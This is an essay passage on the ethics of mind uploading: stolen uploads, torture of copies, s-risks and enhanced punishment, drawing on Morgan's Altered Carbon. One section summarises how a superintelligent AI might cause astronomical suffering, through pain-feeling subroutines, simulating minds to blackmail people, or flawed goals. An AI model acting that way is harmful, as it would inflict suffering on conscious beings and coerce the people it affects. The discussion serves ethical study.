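The science-fiction writer Nigel Seel had already worried about such thefts. Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, quotes Seel's warning that "the moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control". Seel compares an uploaded mind to money in a bank account, which we trust institutions to keep safe although they sometimes fail. He imagines three criminal cases from a future where uploading is common, "The Self-Erasing Murderer", "The Bed-Sit Torturer" and "The Memory Blackmailers". Prisco, who favours uploading, thinks the cases could have come from Morgan's novels. He thinks the worst fate in Morgan's universe is for a sadist to get a "bootleg softcopy" of your stack and torture one or thousands of copies of you forever.

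Both writers want their own uploads to have strong encryption, a device that reports their location, and a function that erases them if somebody steals them. Encryption is probably the most useful of these, because a thief who can't read a recording can't run it. But the owner's machine normally has to decrypt a mind to run it, so a thief could steal it then. The Wei Clinic captures a living man whose mind is already running, so it doesn't have to break any encryption.

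The other two safeguards depend on the thief's carelessness. A recording does nothing until someone runs it, so a thief could copy the raw data onto a machine with no outside connection, then look for the locator and the eraser and remove them before running it. An eraser would also endanger its owner. Kawahara loses her remote backup to a virus, and a built-in erase function would give every enemy a similar means of attack. The eraser would be safest for people with a second backup elsewhere, who could still be restored after losing the stolen copy.

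Prisco accepts that even good safeguards will sometimes fail, and compares mind uploading with the internet. Decades ago, someone could have imagined headlines about a predator who finds children online or terrorists who set off bombs by mobile phone. Such things have happened, but he thinks we can agree that the internet has done much more good than harm. He counters Seel's cases with happier ones, such as a cancer victim who is revived from a preserved brain and meets her grandchildren on a distant colony. He concludes that the only way to avoid all risk is not to be alive, and that he prefers risk.

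The comparison leaves out what makes Prisco's own worst case so bad. A criminal on the internet can ruin a life, but the victim's suffering ends at death, and a bank can refund stolen money. Nobody can undo a year of torture, and a single stolen upload could lead to thousands of victims whose suffering never ends. Even if most uploads go well, it therefore matters how rare the thefts are and how long they last. Prisco's preference for risk is also a reason to let people choose, but nobody in Morgan's world does, because they receive their stacks as small children.

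### Could death be better than uploading?

In an online forum, a reader of *The Age of Em* reached the opposite conclusion to Prisco's and asked others to refute it. The reader argued that if software can hold a mind, someone can steal that mind, and some people are sadists. Over a long enough time, a sadist will almost certainly capture a copy of any given mind, and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows. The reader concluded that destroying people's brains before anyone could upload them would be a kindness, and pictured a soldier facing capture who spends his last minutes making sure the enemy can't recover his comrades' minds.

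The claim about near-certainty holds if the danger never changes. If the chance of capture in any year is p, the chance of at least one capture in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the yearly risk of capture, stays at one in ten thousand, the chance of capture is about 63 per cent over ten thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over a hundred thousand. If better security halved the yearly risk every century, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent, however long the person lived. Someone who might live forever would therefore need defences that keep improving, because even a low yearly risk makes capture almost certain eventually if it stays constant.

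One participant expected something like this to happen. In the age of tribal warfare, people ran a real risk of being captured and enslaved, but in large parts of the world that risk is now very small. Future societies might likewise check what every computer is running, or sell only hardware that blocks torture programs. The participant admitted that both ideas were rather far-fetched, and there are specific reasons to doubt them. Friends and police notice a kidnapping because someone is missing, but a thief can copy a stored mind without anyone going missing. Hardware that detects suffering would require a theory of which programs can suffer, and experts don't agree on one. An authority that inspects every computation would also hold great power over stored minds. The Protectorate has such power and, as Morgan says, breaks its own rule against double-sleeving when convenient.

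The same participant pointed out that if every possible event eventually happens, the prisoner eventually escapes. This is a fair reply to an argument from infinite time, but the prisoner could still suffer for a very long time first. At the fans' figure for full speed, if the police rescued a prisoner after ten years, the prisoner would have lived through at least 2,400 years.

Hanson, an economist, replied that torture isn't usually profitable, so it would make up only a small fraction of what ems experience. He added that anyone worried by the total amount of torture, rather than the fraction, should object to any growing civilization. Another participant noted that blackmail can make torture profitable, and Kawahara's threat against Sarah is an example. The clinic also profits from torture, since clients pay for its results.

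The number of minds a sadist could afford to run would depend on the price of running each one. The reader who began the discussion assumed 20 watts per mind, about what a human brain uses, and compared this with the 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity an American household uses each month. On those figures, a household that gave up its other uses of power could run about 60 minds continuously. Nobody knows whether emulation will ever be that efficient. If it is, the expense will not deter a private sadist, although sadists could still be too few to affect most people.

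None of these calculations would justify killing anyone. Several participants said that people who want to take the risk should be free to take it, and one promised to fight back against any rescuer with a blender. Others objected that the same reasoning would justify killing people in refugee camps because their lives are likely to be painful. The reader answered that a human body limits how much anyone can suffer, whereas an upload has no such limit. This difference makes the possible harm larger, but it doesn't give a stranger the right to decide. The soldier's case is easier to defend if his comrades have asked him to do it.

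Morgan's characters illustrate both possibilities. If someone had melted Sarah's stack to keep it from Kawahara, Sarah would have been safe from torture but would have lost the years in which she left storage and had a daughter. The priests in *Woken Furies* would have been better off if their stacks had been destroyed before Kovacs put them into fighting animals. Someone deciding in advance whether to destroy a stack can't know which of these futures they would be preventing.

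In another discussion, a defender of uploading went to the opposite extreme and argued that nothing is worse than permanent death. The defender reasoned that enough time and technology could repair the damage from any amount of suffering, so being tortured for billions of years and then healed would be much better than dying permanently. They counted about 45 million permanent deaths a year and treated each as at least as bad as suffering as much as possible until the end of the universe. On this view, delaying the technology by ten years would be as bad as condemning nearly half a billion people to that fate.

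The argument for the comparison relies on the hope of repair, but someone who suffers until the end of the universe is never repaired, so that hope can't make their fate better than death. When victims are repaired, they gain a good future, but their torture was still just as bad, as Parfit's hospital cases suggest. Other participants thought suffering should be added up over a whole life, which seems more reasonable than judging the life by how it ends.

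Many people also consider conditions much milder than torture worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said this of being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed. They were predicting how they would feel, and people often adapt better than they expect, but some patients in such conditions do choose euthanasia where the law allows it. The defender of uploading said that a future self who begged for death would need brain repair, but a captor could use the same rule to dismiss a prisoner's pleas.

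People who hold the two extreme views would disagree less if the captive had a safe backup. Destroying the stolen copy would end the torture, and the person could go on living from the backup, so there would be no permanent death in the defender's sense. Someone who regards every running copy as a separate person, however, would say that the stolen copy had died. The two sides would still disagree about a captive who exists nowhere else.

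### When nobody needs to be cruel

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor define as vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Nothing in the novels comes close to that scale. The Wei Clinic tortures its prisoners a few at a time, and even Morgan's wars involve populations that could be much larger.

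Cruelty could be rare and still reach that scale. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If a sadist held one in a billion of them, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, tens of thousands of times the number of people who have ever been born, even if the vast majority of minds were perfectly happy. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome and distinguish it from a net suffering outcome, in which more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. Hanson's reply about small fractions is an argument against net suffering, but it doesn't rule out astronomical suffering.

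Sotala and Gloor come closest to Morgan when they discuss technologies that make cruelty easier. They recall the Roman games, and suggest that a future society might keep criminals alive in endless torment, heal slaves so that their owners could hurt them again, or fill online games with conscious characters whom the players kill by the thousand. They also report West's more hopeful argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people put up with factory farming because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and will give it up when something kinder costs less. Kawahara's case partly supports this, since she uses living women because they are cheaper. But her customers in the series practise on simulated women and then pay extra to kill real ones, so a cheap and harmless substitute would not satisfy them.

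Most of the other causes of suffering in the paper don't require anyone to want to hurt others. Competition alone might produce misery if unhappy workers turned out to be the most productive. Sotala and Gloor quote Bostrom's description of an uploaded worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will be its death, 49 years away. They mention that Hanson expects ems, or uploaded minds, to work most of the time but be generally happy. They reply that this would take luck, since what makes workers productive would also have to make them happy.

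They also describe three ways in which a superintelligent AI could cause suffering:

- It might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. Sotala and Gloor call these suffering subroutines.
- It might run simulations of conscious beings to study them, or mistreat such beings to blackmail someone who cares about them. This is mind crime.
- It might pursue goals that are almost right but contain a terrible flaw, such as giving too much weight to old values that treated suffering as unimportant.

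The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts such dangers by cause. It calls them agential if someone intends the harm, incidental if the harm is a side effect of pursuing a large-scale goal, and natural if no agent is involved. Most of the torture in Morgan's books is agential, whether the torturers want revenge, as Dimi and Kovacs do, or an answer, as the clinic's staff do. The soldiers in *Broken Angels* whose employer sends them to die of radiation suffer incidental harm on a small scale. Kawahara's remark that the staff had no personal interest in Kovacs would also fit an indifferent AI, but the staff know he is in pain and are counting on it.

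The story and the paper agree most closely about blackmail. Sotala and Gloor expect threats like Kawahara's against Sarah, but on a larger scale. As a safety measure, they suggest giving an AI a modest fallback goal in case its main one fails. But they warn that rival AIs could create suffering to control an AI whose fallback goal was to reduce it.

Sotala and Gloor also report a proposal to keep an AI's design far from any that would cause great suffering. If an AI held a complete description of what humans value, one reversed sign in its program could make it pursue the opposite. An AI without that description would have no such target. Morgan's torturers can't be designed this way, and their main restraints are law and the fear of Kovacs. Sotala and Gloor think a well-designed superintelligence might also prevent human cruelty, because it could be powerful enough to stop anyone from running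 a torture program.

In the current debate about digital minds, the difficulty is knowing whether anybody is suffering. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) compares four futures, which differ in whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. The researchers judge that the worst is the one in which AI is conscious but people think it isn't, because people could then cause suffering on an unprecedented scale without realizing it. They think the AI systems of 2024 were probably not conscious, and recommend that nobody try to build a conscious one until researchers know more. Other philosophers doubt that developers will hold back, and worry that controlling AI systems could involve mistreating any that deserve moral consideration.

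Morgan's characters rarely face this uncertainty. Everyone in Bay City assumes that a mind in virtual can feel pain, and the clinic's business depends on it. The nearest exception is Poe, the series' artificial intelligence, because viewers have only his word that he feels no physical pain.

### A thousand-year sentence in a working day

The philosopher Rebecca Roache considered whether a state might one day use such technology for punishment. In 2013, an English court gave the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved and beaten, life sentences with a minimum of thirty years. In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what the couple had done, and listed technologies that could make such a sentence more severe. Doctors might extend criminals' lives so they could serve for centuries. Drugs might make time seem to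 pass more slowly, and with robot guards, prisons would no longer need to keep prisoners content for the sake of human staff.

Her remaining suggestion was to upload the criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than normal. The criminal could then serve a thousand years in about eight and a half hours, followed by a few hours of rehabilitation. This is several thousand times faster than virtual in the fans' account, where a thousand years would take about four years outside. Roache seriously doubted that anyone would ever show that an upload is the criminal and not a copy. If it is a copy, the state would be punishing someone who had only just come into existence.

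The sentence Roache describes is almost the reverse of prison storage in the novels. Irene Elliott experiences none of her thirty years in storage but loses that time with her family. Roache's prisoner would experience a thousand years and could return the same evening to a family who had hardly missed them. After that long, the prisoner might remember little of the crime, and by Morgan's argument about karma it would then be unfair to keep punishing them.

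One commenter on the post, Owen, objected that a longer life might be a benefit, since most prisoners prefer life in prison to execution. He added that if an upload's years were bad enough to count as a punishment, they would amount to psychological torture. Another, David, argued that the state could already make sentences more severe with whips, racks and starvation diets but refuses to for moral reasons, so new technology doesn't change the question. Roache replied that technology might be able to make punishments harsher than any current sentence without making them inhumane.

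Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that the faster sentences would fall outside any such gap. If a drug speeds up a prisoner's thoughts but not the world around them, nothing happens quickly enough to occupy them, and they are left alone with their own mind. Simulated hard labour would leave the body unharmed, but Davies expected the psychological damage to be severe enough to justify a ban. He admitted he had no principle for telling severe punishment from torture. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about punishment, replied that people adapt to hardship better than we tend to think, though he agreed that extra suffering does nothing for rehabilitation or public safety. The research on torture survivors gives Davies some support, since it found lasting harm in people whose captors had not injured them physically.

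In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen argues that on some plausible theories of subjective duration, how long a pain feels makes no difference in itself to how bad it is. If that applies to minds on fast computers, a sentence of a thousand years served in an afternoon would be much closer in severity to an afternoon's punishment. A retributivist, who wants the punishment to be proportional to the crime, would then find the sentence far too light, while anyone who thinks that every felt year counts would find it monstrous. A court would have to settle whether felt duration matters before it could say whether the sentence was just.

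Newspapers covered the idea in 2014 after an interview with Roache and her colleagues, and some reported that she was a scientist developing such punishments. In *The future of punishment*, Roache answered that she endorsed none of them and wanted philosophers to examine them before anyone used them. Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, had already accused her of advocacy disguised as neutral inquiry, because in the original post she argued at length for harsher punishment and raised no ethical objection to it. This is somewhat unfair, since she also expressed doubts about uploading and called it debatable what counts as humane. But the post's tone makes Schulman's reading understandable, and Roache later conceded to a commenter that she should have distinguished raising an idea from endorsing it.

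### How far the novel's influence can be traced

Morgan's influence on this literature is easiest to show in Seel and Prisco. Seel quotes Morgan in his warning, according to Prisco, who himself uses the trilogy to explain what a virtual hell would be. The novels gave both men vivid examples, but a worry about stolen minds could have come from many other sources. Hanson, who had published his own forecast two years earlier, discusses the story only to reject it as a forecast.

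The other writers mention different fiction. Sotala and Gloor refer to *Westworld*, Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a killer spends thousands of years listening to the same Christmas song. They do not cite Morgan. Roache names *Star Trek* and a novel by Vernor Vinge as precedents for her proposed punishments. Morgan has named an episode of *Star Trek* as a precedent for his technology, so some of the resemblance between his prisons and her proposals may come from older science fiction that both of them knew. The forum argument for destroying brains began with Hanson's book.

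Outside philosophy and forecasting, the novel clearly influenced *Eclipse Phase*, a role-playing game in which players move between bodies and can exist as several copies. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the game lists Morgan among the novelists whose ideas it remixes, and a post on the game's forum reports that the rulebook credits *Altered Carbon*. Its developer Rob Boyle told Nerdist that his team was already considering a similar setting when they came across the book. Morgan's gritty treatment of mind uploading, an idea other writers had been discussing for years, impressed him. The game's introduction also warns players about "existential risks" to humanity, but nothing in Boyle's account suggests that this came from Morgan.
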